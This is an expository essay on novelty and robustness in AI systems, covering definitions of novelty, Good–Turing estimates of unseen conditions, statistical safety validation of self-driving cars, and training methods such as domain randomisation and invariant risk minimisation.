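A rare condition is not necessarily novel. Chess players seldom promote a pawn to a knight, but the rules allow it and a competent program is built to handle it. If the rooks and bishops swapped starting squares, however, the program would face a novel condition in every game. Gamage and colleagues call traffic accidents generally novel for self-driving cars because they are rare in training data and each looks different. Under the definition based on assumptions, rarity only makes novelty more likely. A dented car at the roadside may not break any assumption, but a car on its roof breaks the assumption that cars rest on their wheels.

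Novelty differs from distribution shift, which concerns the statistics of many cases, because a single case can break an assumption. The move from day to night driving in the first section is novel only to developers who relied on the old mix of pictures. It isn't novel to those who planned for any mix, because it makes none of their assumptions false. Researchers disagree about how the two concepts relate. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) treats novelty as including both domain shift and changes in how the world responds to actions. Boult and colleagues allow a change in frequencies to count as world novelty even when no new kind of object appears.

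Difference alone is an even weaker criterion. Every living room differs from every other, so a definition that counted details such as a new cushion would make everything novel. Doctor and colleagues come close to this by defining novelty as any element absent from the agent's earlier training environments. The function $D$ avoids the problem by assigning zero dissimilarity to states that are equivalent for the task. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025), which merges the three spaces of Boult and colleagues into one, likewise lets the designer choose a measure that ignores changes irrelevant to the task.

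### Novelty that does not matter

Researchers often call a novelty that a system should ignore a "nuisance novelty", and Scheirer uses the phrase in roughly this way. An overly sensitive detector will flag every one. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (2021) applies the framework of Boult and colleagues to a system that reads handwriting, where novelties include new characters, writers and backgrounds. An unknown character matters to someone who only wants the words, but a new background should not.

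The formal definition differs in a way that matters for safety. Boult and colleagues call a novelty with minimal regret "managed", and they call a novelty a "nuisance" if its regret in the world differs significantly from its regret as judged from observations. For example, a new lamp in one house might cast reflections that look like spills, so a mopping robot appears to be failing although the floor is clean. In another house, a new detergent might slowly ruin the varnish in a way that the robot's camera cannot detect, so the robot appears to be succeeding. The formal definition counts both the harmless lamp and the damaging detergent as nuisance novelties.

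In the environmental account, Molineaux and colleagues count a new property of an object only if it affects what can happen in the environment or how performance is scored. This test excludes the colour of a cushion but still allows changes that make no difference to a given agent, such as a new lock on a room it never enters.

Test designers who want to study adaptation need a stricter criterion. Gamage and colleagues build each of their tasks so that no solution can bypass the novelty. In their example, the lane in a bowling game becomes slippery, and a player cannot reach the pins without rolling the ball over it. *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues, 2021) goes further and considers changes that make a task impossible unless the agent uses the novelty.

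### Four hard cases

**A new combination of familiar things.** If the rooks and bishops swap starting squares in chess, every piece still moves as it always did. Whether the resulting position is novel by the formula above depends on what $D$ compares. If $D$ compares lists of pieces, the dissimilarity is zero. If it compares whole boards, the position is novel, but so is almost every position after the first twenty moves of an ordinary game. The swap differs from those positions because it breaks an assumption behind any library of memorised openings, that the game starts from the standard arrangement, while an unfamiliar mid-game position reached by legal play breaks no assumption.

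**A change can affect one strategy and not another.** Balloch and colleagues describe a small grid world where a yellow key opens a door until, without warning, only a blue key does. An agent that has learned to fetch the yellow key fails, but one that tries every key until one works would carry on, because it does not rely on colour. Both agents face the same change, so the change alone cannot explain why only one fails. Holder and colleagues report real cases in SAIL-ON of agents that did not adapt but were unaffected, because their approach did not depend on the details that had changed.

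Some changes make a strategy wasteful but don't stop it from working. If the door is now unlocked, the agent with the yellow key still gets through, but it may keep fetching a key it no longer needs. Balloch and colleagues call this a "shortcut" novelty, which makes the best solution shorter. A "barrier" makes it longer, and a "delta" leaves its length the same.

Suppose a polished floor gets smoother each day, so that a robot's wheels slip 2% of the time at first and 0.01 percentage points more every day after that. Let $D$ be the difference in slip and $\delta$ be one percentage point. Each day is within 0.01 points of the day before, which is already in the agent's experience, so the formula never counts the floor as novel. Yet if the designers assumed that slip would stay below 10%, their assumption fails after 800 days. Comparing each day only with the training data would have caught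 the change after about 100. Boult and colleagues do allow $D$ to depend on the agent's whole history, so a designer could choose a measure that detects drift, but would have to think of drift first. The environmental account avoids this difficulty because it compares the old floor with the new one directly. Holder and colleagues restrict open-world AI to sudden changes, which excludes the polished floor from their field, although a household robot could still encounter one.

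A condition can be novel to a learned system but not to its designers, so it helps to specify to whom it is novel. For example, the designers of a robot vacuum cleaner may know that people put up Christmas trees but collect all their training pictures in July, when no trees are up. Comparing the designers' knowledge with the training data would reveal the missing trees, but not conditions that the designers had not thought of.

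### Can the two accounts be reconciled?

Scheirer, who helped to develop the agent-relative framework, lists this among the open questions of the field. A partial answer seems possible for controlled tests. If every agent has practised only in the original environment, a transformation that produces states unlike any in that environment is novel on both accounts. Even then, two agents may have different histories because they explored different rooms. The two accounts match less well for systems with a large and poorly documented training history. A language model's training data may well include descriptions of chess with shuffled starting positions, so a tester who swaps the rooks and bishops has transformed the game without knowing whether the change is new to the model.

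Scheirer also asks whether any existing theory makes predictions that could guide the design of agents. Boult and colleagues predict that novelties will be harder to handle when dissimilarity in the world and dissimilarity in the observations disagree, so an invisible sideways force would be harder to handle than a visible obstacle. This is plausible, but a designer could not use it to decide what to build.

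### Preparing for what nobody has described

There seems to be something contradictory about designing for unforeseen conditions. Langley wants vehicles that can respond to changes their designers did not foresee, and illustrates them with unfamiliar kelp that fouls the propellers. But having read this, a designer has foreseen the kelp. The argument can be set out in three steps:

1. To prepare a system for a condition, or to test it there, somebody must describe the condition.
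2. Whoever describes a condition has foreseen it.
3. Therefore nobody can prepare a system for an unforeseen condition, or test it in one.

The first premise is weak because a designer can describe a class of conditions without listing its members. The rule about fire engines in the previous section covers such a class. A robot vacuum cleaner might also have a rule to switch off its motor whenever its wheels turn but it does not move. The designer may have had chair legs in mind, but the rule also works for a dropped scarf, a sleeping cat or a toy first sold ten years later. Langley (2022), in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, makes a related point about agents that learn. Some researchers have taken "open-world" to mean that the problem must be entirely unconstrained, which he calls unrealistic. An agent that has to learn quickly needs some restriction on what it considers,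 and he proposes restrictions that describe physical environments in general, such as that they contain objects, places and processes.

Molineaux and colleagues intend their language to generate transformations at random from rules that testers specify, so testers need not think of each novelty themselves. Scheirer recommends making the space of possible novelties too large for anyone to program responses to most of them by hand.

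The conclusion also leaves out who foresaw the condition. A tester can describe a condition that the designers have never considered, as long as the tester does not tell them about it. SAIL-ON kept its evaluators and designers apart for this reason.

These replies resolve only part of the paradox. Someone has to decide what each class covers, and that decision can leave cases out. The rule about trapped wheels does nothing when the robot runs through spilt paint, because the robot can still move freely as it spreads the paint over the carpet. Separating testers from designers still misses whatever neither group has imagined, and Holder and colleagues concede that true open-world tasks, even in simulation, are "those we have not yet considered". Designers can widen their classes and recruit more imaginative testers, but neither step shows how often a system will meet something outside every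 class they have described.

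## Estimating how much has not been seen

A company can use a log of past trips to estimate the unseen mass, which is the probability that the next trip will bring a type of condition not yet in the log. The number of types that appear only once in the log helps to estimate this probability.

Naturalists worked on this problem first. Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in British Malaya and wondered how many new species he would find in another two. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Fisher, Corbet and Williams used the counts of rare species to learn about the species missing from such a sample. If a collector has caught many species only once, there are probably many other rare species that he missed by chance. If every species has turned up dozens of times, few are likely to be missing.

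### The Good–Turing estimate

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a formula for estimating how much has not been seen while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) mentions an interpretation of the formula that also serves as an informal derivation.

Suppose a robotaxi company sorts 10,000 trips by type of condition, such as "night, heavy rain, roadworks", and finds that 120 types occur exactly once. Now take one trip out of the log at random and pretend that it is the next trip. Its type is new only if none of the other 9,999 trips shares it, and that is true of 120 trips. The chance of a new type is therefore about

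$$\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{120}{10{,}000}=1.2\%$$

where $f_1$ is the number of types seen once and $n$ is the number of trips. On average this is exactly right for a log of 9,999 trips, and one more trip makes almost no difference.

Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, point out that giving each type a probability equal to its share of the log leaves nothing for unseen types and overestimates the probability of the rare types that did appear. The Good–Turing method corrects both errors. It estimates the combined probability of the types seen exactly $k$ times as $(k+1)f_{k+1}/n$. If 45 types occur twice in the company's log, the 120 types seen once have an estimated combined probability of $2\times45/10{,}000=0.9\%$, although they make up 1.2% of the trips. Lee and Böhme also used a search algorithm to find estimators with about 80% of Good–Turing's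 mean squared error.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee, due to McAllester and Ortiz, for how far the estimate can be from the true unseen mass $M$. With probability at least $1-\gamma$,

$$\left|M-\frac{f_1}{n}\right|\le\frac1n+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

For 10,000 trips and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is about 5 percentage points, so the guarantee only places the unseen mass between 0 and 6.3%. The company would need about 260,000 trips to reduce the margin to one point. But the guarantee covers every possible distribution, and the usual error is much smaller. A count of 120 rare types typically varies by about 11 between samples, which changes the estimate by about 0.1 percentage points.

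Even 0.1 points is a lot when the danger is very rare. A company may need to know whether an unseen condition comes up once in a million trips or once in ten million, but both are practically zero on this scale. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no estimator can get the *relative* size of the unseen mass right for every distribution, however much data is available. Their proof uses pairs of distributions that can produce identical samples although the unseen mass is 1.4 times as large in one as in the other. Good–Turing does get it right, given enough data, when the distribution has a heavy tail of rare types.

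The estimate also relies on future trips coming from the same mix of conditions as past ones. A log from July cannot be used to estimate how often the cars will meet snow in January. The 1.2% is the frequency of all new types, including harmless ones such as carnival floats that the car passes without trouble.

### Blind-spot mass

One example of a condition is seldom enough to train on. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore count every type with fewer than $\tau$ examples, where the developer chooses the threshold $\tau$:

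$$B_n(\tau)=\sum_x P(x)\,\mathbf 1\{N_n(x)<\tau\}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability of meeting type $x$ in use, $N_n(x)$ is the number of examples of it among $n$ cases, and the last factor is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With $\tau=1$ this is the ordinary unseen mass. A model's overall accuracy is then

$$\text{Acc}=(1-B)\,\text{Acc}_{\text{supported}}+B\,\text{Acc}_{\text{blind}}$$

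The equation is a weighted average, like the pedestrian detector's accuracy over day and night pictures, and holds for any division of cases into two groups. Pal and colleagues call this a "coverage-imposed ceiling", but it limits accuracy only if the model does badly on types with few examples, and developers have to measure that separately.

Pal and colleagues applied the measure to 1,674 short recordings from wrist sensors, which a model sorts into activities such as walking or falling, and to 275 hospital admissions sorted by main diagnosis. With a threshold of five examples, the blind-spot mass was about 95% in both.

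The figure for the wrist sensors depends heavily on how finely the researchers divided the conditions. The five activities for which they list counts have between 122 and 307 recordings each, so if each activity were one type, none of these types would have fewer than five recordings. The researchers got 95% by also dividing the recordings, in narrow steps, by the tilt of the sensor and the strength of the movement. For 95% of 1,674 recordings to belong to types with at most four recordings each, there must have been at least about 400 types. In a public data set that they divided less finely, they split the same data from 14 activities into 44 types and then 78, and the blind-spot mass rose each time. With fine enough steps, every recording would be its own type and the figure would be 100%.

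Pal and colleagues reply that a coarse division hides real differences and so understates the problem. That is true if the differences affect the model's performance, but a classifier that works equally well at every tilt does not need five examples at each angle.

The hospital figure comes from a very small sample, a demonstration version of a larger database. Of the 275 admissions, 261 had a main diagnosis that appeared fewer than five times in the sample. Even a diagnosis that accounts for 1% of all admissions has about an 86% chance of appearing that rarely in a sample of this size. The full database could give a very different result.

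The paper presents its measure as a Good–Turing method, but its results come from setting each type's probability equal to its share of the sample. This always gives a blind-spot mass of zero at a threshold of one, but it matters much less at a threshold of five. There, the Good–Turing version would count recordings in types with up to five examples, whereas the paper counted those with up to four, so the corrected figure would be at least as high.

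The exact agreement between the two data sets is weak evidence that 95% is typical of learned systems, because dividing tilt into different steps would have changed one of the figures. The measure is more useful for comparing conditions within a single division, where developers can see which types contribute most to the total. Pal and colleagues also weight types by the harm an error would do, so falls count for more than walking.

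### What a test without failures shows

A company also wants to know how often its system will fail in both familiar and new conditions. ISO 21448 requires statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is low enough, as Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024).

The simplest case is a test in which nothing goes wrong. If each trip has a probability $p$ of failure, the probability that $n$ independent trips all succeed is

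$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

If $p$ is the failure rate per trip, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ trips falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. So $n$ trips without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. For 10,000 trips, this limit is about 3 in 10,000.

The same test gives a rough idea of how the system copes with new conditions. The 120 trips whose types occurred only once can stand in for trips with unseen types, provided that the developers had not trained the system on them. The system did not fail on any of these trips, which puts its failure rate in such conditions below about $3/120$, or 2.5%. This bound is much weaker than the one for trips in general.

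*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show how safe they are compared with American drivers. Those drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the distances for 95% confidence.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
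|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if the cars have no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove by test-driving alone, before release, that their cars caused fewer deaths.

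By September 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). The company calculates that they had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives as a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025, a difference far too large to be chance. The distance is still too short for a useful comparison of deaths, because human drivers would have had only about three at the rate in the RAND report.

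### Why old miles may not count

All these calculations assume that the failure rate stays the same throughout the test. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman (2025) lists reasons why a mileage total may not show that a fleet is acceptably safe. Any software update, or any change in where the cars drive, could invalidate the earlier experience. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and gets new software every Monday. If only the miles on the current version count, a week without a death shows only that the rate is below 75 per 100 million miles, about 70 times the human rate. Discarding all earlier miles is probably too strict, because many updates change little. But a company that counts them needs some evidence that the update did not make the car worse at anything it used to do well.

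Koopman also warns that the human crash rate varies a lot with the circumstances, and that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering baseline. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. Replacing the study's human figure with the RAND report's national figure of 1.9 would change the reduction from 68% to 33%. This does not show that the study chose a bad baseline, because the two human figures may well cover different roads and define a crash differently.

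The last item on Koopman's list is that an average can hide concentrated risks. A fleet could have fewer crashes overall and still shift some of the danger from its passengers to pedestrians.

### Getting more evidence from each mile

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed ten ways to shorten road tests. They start from the rule in ISO 21448 that a test without failures must cover a distance of $-\ln(\alpha)/A$, where $A$ is the highest acceptable rate of harm and $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of passing a system that is not good enough. At $\alpha=5\%$, this is the $3/n$ rule again. The easiest way to shorten the test is to accept less confidence. The standard's example uses 67% confidence, and 99% would require about four times the distance. Betschinske and colleagues regard lowering confidence without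 a good reason as a serious threat to the result.

A better approach is to split a rare failure into a more common event and the chance that this event leads to the failure. Suppose a car with automatic emergency braking must not brake needlessly more than once in ten million kilometres. Testing this directly would take 30 million kilometres. But if at most one in a thousand of the software's wrong collision predictions leads to braking, wrong predictions are acceptable up to once in 10,000 kilometres. Driving 30,000 kilometres without one would be enough to show that they are no more common than this.

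The engineers still have to establish the figure of one in a thousand. By the same rule, they need 3,000 wrong predictions with no braking, and at one wrong prediction per 10,000 kilometres, the car would have to drive 30 million kilometres to collect them. The method saves distance only if the predictions can come from elsewhere, such as recordings made with an earlier model of the car. Engineers then need to show that the old recordings produce the same kinds of wrong prediction as the new car would, and Betschinske and colleagues found no established way to do this.

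Extreme value analysis estimates the risk of collision from near misses. Engineers measure how close a car came to a collision on each occasion, fit a curve to the closest cases and extend it to actual collisions. In published studies, this method needed much less driving than a direct test and agreed with accident statistics, but the estimates depended strongly on how the researchers measured closeness. The method also seems likely to miss hazards that give no warning. For example, a car that mistakes emergency tape for harmless plastic may have no near misses before it drives through the tape.

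Replaying recorded drives through new software partly addresses Koopman's point about updates. If engineers have validated the replay and changed only the software, they don't need to repeat the road test after each change during development. A new or repositioned sensor makes the recordings much less useful. Another proposal is to drive mainly on difficult routes and correct for this afterwards by importance sampling, but Betschinske and colleagues found no one who had done this in road tests. They concluded that every approach had gaps or other substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace road testing.

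### Heavy tails and the limits of finding and fixing

Developers repair the failures they find, so a disappointing test might still lead to a safe car. Whether it does depends on how many types of hazard make up the failure rate. Imagine one city with 100 types of hazard that a car handles badly, each of which it meets once per million miles. Another city has 100,000 such types, each of which the car meets once per billion miles. The overall rate is the same in both cities, one hazard per 10,000 miles. The developers drive the car ten million miles in each city and then repair every failure they have found.

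| After ten million miles | City with 100 types | City with 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards met | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Types found | almost certainly all 100 | about 995, or 1% |
| Types met only once | almost certainly none | about 990 |
| Distance per hazard after perfect repairs | no hazards left | about 10,100 miles |

In the second city, the engineers have made ten times as many repairs, but the car is only 1% better. They would have to drive nearly 700 million miles to find even half of the types.

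Koopman (2018) made this argument in *Software Risk and Autonomy* with distances a hundred times as long, and concluded that the repairs would give "no real improvement". In his slides, he put a question mark after the statement that the real world has a heavy tail. In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he says that engineers expect driving to have a heavy tail.

Real roads probably have both common and rare hazards. If each kind caused half of the failures, the first ten million miles of testing and repair would double the distance between hazards, and the next ten million would increase it by only about 1%. A company that extrapolated from its early progress would greatly overestimate its later progress.

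The company can find out which situation it is in by applying Good–Turing to its log of failures, not to all trips. In the city with 100,000 types, about 990 of the 1,000 failures are of a type that occurred only once, so about 99% of future failures will be of new types. In the city with 100 types, the estimate is zero. The proportion of one-off failures therefore also estimates how much of the failure rate will remain after the company has repaired everything in the log. If this proportion is high, continuing to find and fix failures this way is a poor use of money, and the company should look for changes that help with hazards it has not found.

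### When one repair covers many hazards

The calculation assumes that each repair removes only one type of hazard, but an engineer who teaches a car to stop for a ladder may also have taught it to stop for a mattress. Suppose the 100,000 types form 1,000 families of 100, and repairing any member of a family repairs all of it. The car then meets each family once per ten million miles on average. Ten million miles of testing finds about 63% of the families, and after the repairs the car meets a hazard only once in 27,000 miles. If each family had 1,000 types instead, the second city would be the same as the first.

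Koopman accepts part of this. In an early post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he wrote that generalising from road data to classes of unusual situations "will help". Pal and colleagues recommend a similar approach for wearable sensors. If the software adjusts for walking speed, examples at one pace also count as examples at another.

But a repair can also fail to cover every hazard of its own type. Koopman's essay cites a report that a school district tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that systems trained as a single network from camera to steering are harder to correct, though he says the cause is still unclear. Other hazards are new combinations of familiar things, where applying a general skill can lead to the wrong action. A car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed post and then drive on, even if a pedestrian is leaning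 on the post. But if a road worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round.

Koopman thinks developers will probably not solve the heavy-tail problem by training in the foreseeable future, and notes that robotaxi companies already rely on remote staff for situations the software cannot resolve. He thinks nobody will find every case, so the question is whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

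A company can measure how far its repairs carry over to other types of hazard. After repairing the 995 types it found in the second city, it can drive another ten million miles and count the hazards. It should find about 990 if each repair covered only its own type, or about 370 if each covered a family of 100 types.

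## Robustness: one fixed policy for many environments

A policy is robust if it performs acceptably across a range of environments without being changed. The range matters, since a car can be robust to rain but useless in snow. Robustness is attractive where there are too many hazards to find and fix one at a time, because a robust policy may also cope with hazards nobody has found. Methods for achieving robustness are needed because ordinary training often does not determine how a model will behave in unfamiliar conditions. Most of these methods change either the training conditions or the quantity that training minimises.

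### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes a simple way to detect underspecification, where models with equal test scores behave differently elsewhere. The researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, which determines a model's initial numbers and the order of its training pictures. The standard deviation of the models' accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on the standard ImageNet test set and 2.4 points on pixelated versions of the same pictures. A developer who had trained just one of these models could not have told from its ImageNet score whether it was among the better or the worse ones at pixelated pictures.

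*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes medical examples. Models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina differed more in performance on images from a new type of camera than their ordinary test scores suggested. Models that recognise skin conditions had stable overall accuracy, but the random seed affected how well they did on particular skin types.

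Collecting more data of the same kind often does not help to choose between such models. Suppose that $f$ and $g$ have the same expected loss on the distribution $P$ that supplies both the training and the test data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(f(x),y)]=\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(g(x),y)]$$

A larger test set from $P$ measures accuracy more precisely, but it can't separate two models that are equally accurate on $P$. For example, if every cow in $P$ stands on grass and every camel stands on sand, a model that uses the animal's shape and a model that uses only the background are both always right. They would still be tied after another million pictures from $P$, but one photograph of a cow on a beach would separate them. More data from $P$ helps only if shape and background sometimes indicate different animals there. If 1% of the cows in $P$ were on beaches, a large enough test would show that the background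 model makes more mistakes.

D'Amour and Heller recommend that developers write stress tests for each application, such as a test on pictures from a new camera. These tests can reveal differences between models that performed equally well in training, but only in conditions that somebody has thought to test. Policies that pursue different goals can also perform equally well in training if those goals happened to coincide there, as the next section discusses.

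### Randomising the simulator

Robots often practise in simulation because practice on real hardware is slow and can be dangerous, but a simulator never looks or behaves exactly like the real world. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) tried to solve this with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator widely instead of making it more realistic. With enough variation, the real world might look to the network like one more version of the simulator.

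Each network had to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. For each training image, the simulator chose random positions for the objects, random lighting, a slightly different camera position, and up to ten extra objects. It also covered every surface with a random colour, gradient or chequered pattern, so the images did not look like a real room. The researchers tested the networks on 480 real photographs of eight geometric shapes. The networks' average error was about 1.5 cm. A robot using these estimates picked up the right object from a cluttered table in 38 of 40 attempts.

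*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) expresses the method as an expected loss. Let $x$ be the properties that matter to the task, such as the object's position, and $e$ the properties that do not, such as its texture. The simulator turns them into an image $o(x,e)$, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x,e}\big[\ell\big(f(o(x,e)),\,y\big)\big]$$

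If the correct answer $y$ does not depend on $e$, this loss encourages the network to ignore $e$. For example, in a simulator where every cube was red, a network could find cubes by looking for red, but with random colours it has to use their shape. Randomisation therefore rules out some of the solutions that underspecification leaves open, but the designers have to choose which properties to include in $e$, and that choice is an environmental assumption.

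Tobin and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The networks did much worse when trained with fewer than 1,000 different textures. Without extra objects in training, the average error on cluttered tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, so varying the textures, lighting and camera position had not taught the network to ignore clutter. But training with one kind of clutter did carry over to another. After a network had trained with geometric shapes around a can of Spam, the robot picked up the can in nine of ten attempts when it was among real food items that the network had never seen.

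### Training for the worst case

Domain randomisation minimises an average, so a policy can still do very badly in an uncommon environment. Distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the worst expected loss over a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions:

$$\min_f\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

In a common version, developers divide their data into groups, such as day and night, and let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every mixture of these groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is never higher than the largest of them. Training therefore only has to reduce the largest group loss, which it does by giving more weight to whichever group currently has it.

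The pedestrian detector in the first section was right on 98% of daytime pictures and 70% of night pictures. Suppose another version is right on 94% and 85%. If nine tenths of the test pictures are taken in daytime, the first version scores 95.2% and the second 93.1%, so a developer who looks only at the average will choose the first. The second is better by the criterion used in worst-case training, because its accuracy is at least 85% for any mixture of day and night. On winter evenings, when six in ten pictures are taken at night, the second version would score 88.6% and the first 81.2%.

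This guarantee covers only mixtures of the groups in the data, so it does not apply to wet snow on the lens if no group contains it.

Another problem is that one hopeless group can dominate training. If no model can get below 40% error in dense fog, the worst case will always be fog, and training will have no reason to improve anything else. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe a version that subtracts a baseline $r_e$ from the loss $R^e(f)$ in each environment $e$:

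$$\min_f\;\max_{e}\;\big[R^e(f)-r_e\big]$$

If the baseline error for fog is 40%, a model with 41% error there is only one percentage point above the baseline, so training can focus on the night pictures.

Arjovsky and colleagues also proved that, under some technical conditions, the solution to this problem is a stationary point of a weighted average of the ordinary losses. Worst-case training is thus closely related to ordinary training with different weights on the environments. A model trained this way can still rely on a misleading cue if that cue works reasonably well in every environment.

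### Looking for a relation that stays constant

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this problem with cows and camels. In pictures from one country, 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in pictures from another, 90% do. To complete the example, suppose that camels stand on sand at the same rates, that the two animals are equally common, and that many are half hidden, so a model that uses only shape is right 75% of the time. In a third country, which supplies no training data, most cows are on beaches and most camels are on grass.

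| Cue the model uses | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training on the pooled pictures produces a model that relies on the background, which is right 85% of the time on average. Worst-case training does the same, because the background's worst-case accuracy is 80%, compared with 75% for the other cue. Using both cues does not help, since the most accurate rule on the training data is to follow the background whenever they conflict. Both methods therefore produce a model that is right only 10% of the time in the third country.

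The training data do contain a warning, because the background is more reliable in one country than in the other, while shape is equally reliable in both. Developers lose this information if they shuffle all the pictures together, as they usually do. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the environments separate and looks for features whose relation to the answer stays the same. Formally, it looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input and a classifier $w$ on top of it such that $w$ is the best possible classifier for that representation in every training environment at once:

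$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_{e}R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

This is hard to compute, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty. They fix $w$ at 1, treat $\Phi$ as the whole model and minimise

$$\sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The second term measures how quickly the loss in an environment would change if someone scaled the model's output up or down slightly. Suppose a model uses the background and is 85% confident in its answers. It could reduce its loss in the first country by being less confident and in the second by being more confident, so it incurs a penalty in both. A model that uses shape and is 75% confident could not reduce its loss with either change, so it incurs no penalty. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty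 relative to ordinary accuracy.

The method needs environments in which misleading cues, such as the background, vary in how well they predict the label. If 90% of the cows stood on grass in both countries, the background would seem as stable a cue as the shape. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM finds the right features for linear models when there are enough environments and they vary enough, but they could not prove the same for nonlinear models such as neural networks.

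*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a predictor that behaves like the ideal invariant one on nearly all the training inputs and like an ordinarily trained one on all other inputs. Its invariance penalty can be tiny. But in an environment far enough from the training ones, almost every input is of the second kind, so the predictor relies on the misleading cues again. A small penalty on the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model will work in a very different environment.

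### Comparing the special methods with ordinary training

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of methods for making models work in unseen environments but had tested them under different conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training with eight of these methods on seven collections of images. Each collection contained several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same things. They held out one environment at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the one held out. They trained 45,900 networks in all.

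Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy. The best special method averaged 67.2%, and several did worse than ordinary training. The table shows these averages and the results on Colored MNIST, a test that Arjovsky and colleagues designed for IRM. It consists of red and green handwritten digits. Colour is as reliable as background was in the cow example, and shape is as reliable as it was there.

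| Method | All seven collections | Colored MNIST | Colored MNIST, with settings chosen on the held-out environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Worst-case training | 65.5% | 52.0% | 61.2% |

IRM had a large advantage on Colored MNIST only when the researchers used data from the held-out environment to choose settings such as $\lambda$. The cow example shows why. On validation pictures from the first two countries, a model that follows the background scores higher than one that follows shape, so a developer who picks the best-scoring settings will pick a $\lambda$ too small to have any effect. To choose well, the developer needs pictures from the third country, but nobody has examples from an environment they did not foresee.

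For the ordinary training in this comparison, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier studies and tuned it thoroughly. For most of the collections, they also cropped, flipped and recoloured the training pictures at random. They describe these alterations as removing features, and the technique resembles domain randomisation applied to real photographs. A designer who recolours pictures is guessing that colour will not matter. In these experiments, such guesses worked about as well as methods designed to learn from the data what matters.

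Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow that the special methods may sometimes help. They point out that each method relies on a different assumption about what will stay constant, and that nobody can test that assumption before the new environment arrives. They also doubt that some of the tasks were realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect a few labelled ones.

### Practice at the edge of the learner's ability

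Training an agent in purely random environments can be wasteful, because many are too easy to teach it anything and some are impossible. In unsupervised environment design, a program called the teacher chooses the environments that another program, the student, trains in. The designers leave some parameters $\theta$ of the environment open, such as the positions of the start, the goal and the walls in a maze, and the teacher sets them. In *Towards Agent-Based Test Support Systems*, Ogbodo, Rogers and colleagues (2025) trace the method to work by Dennis and colleagues in 2020 and use it to train an agent that places vibration sensors on a steel structure.

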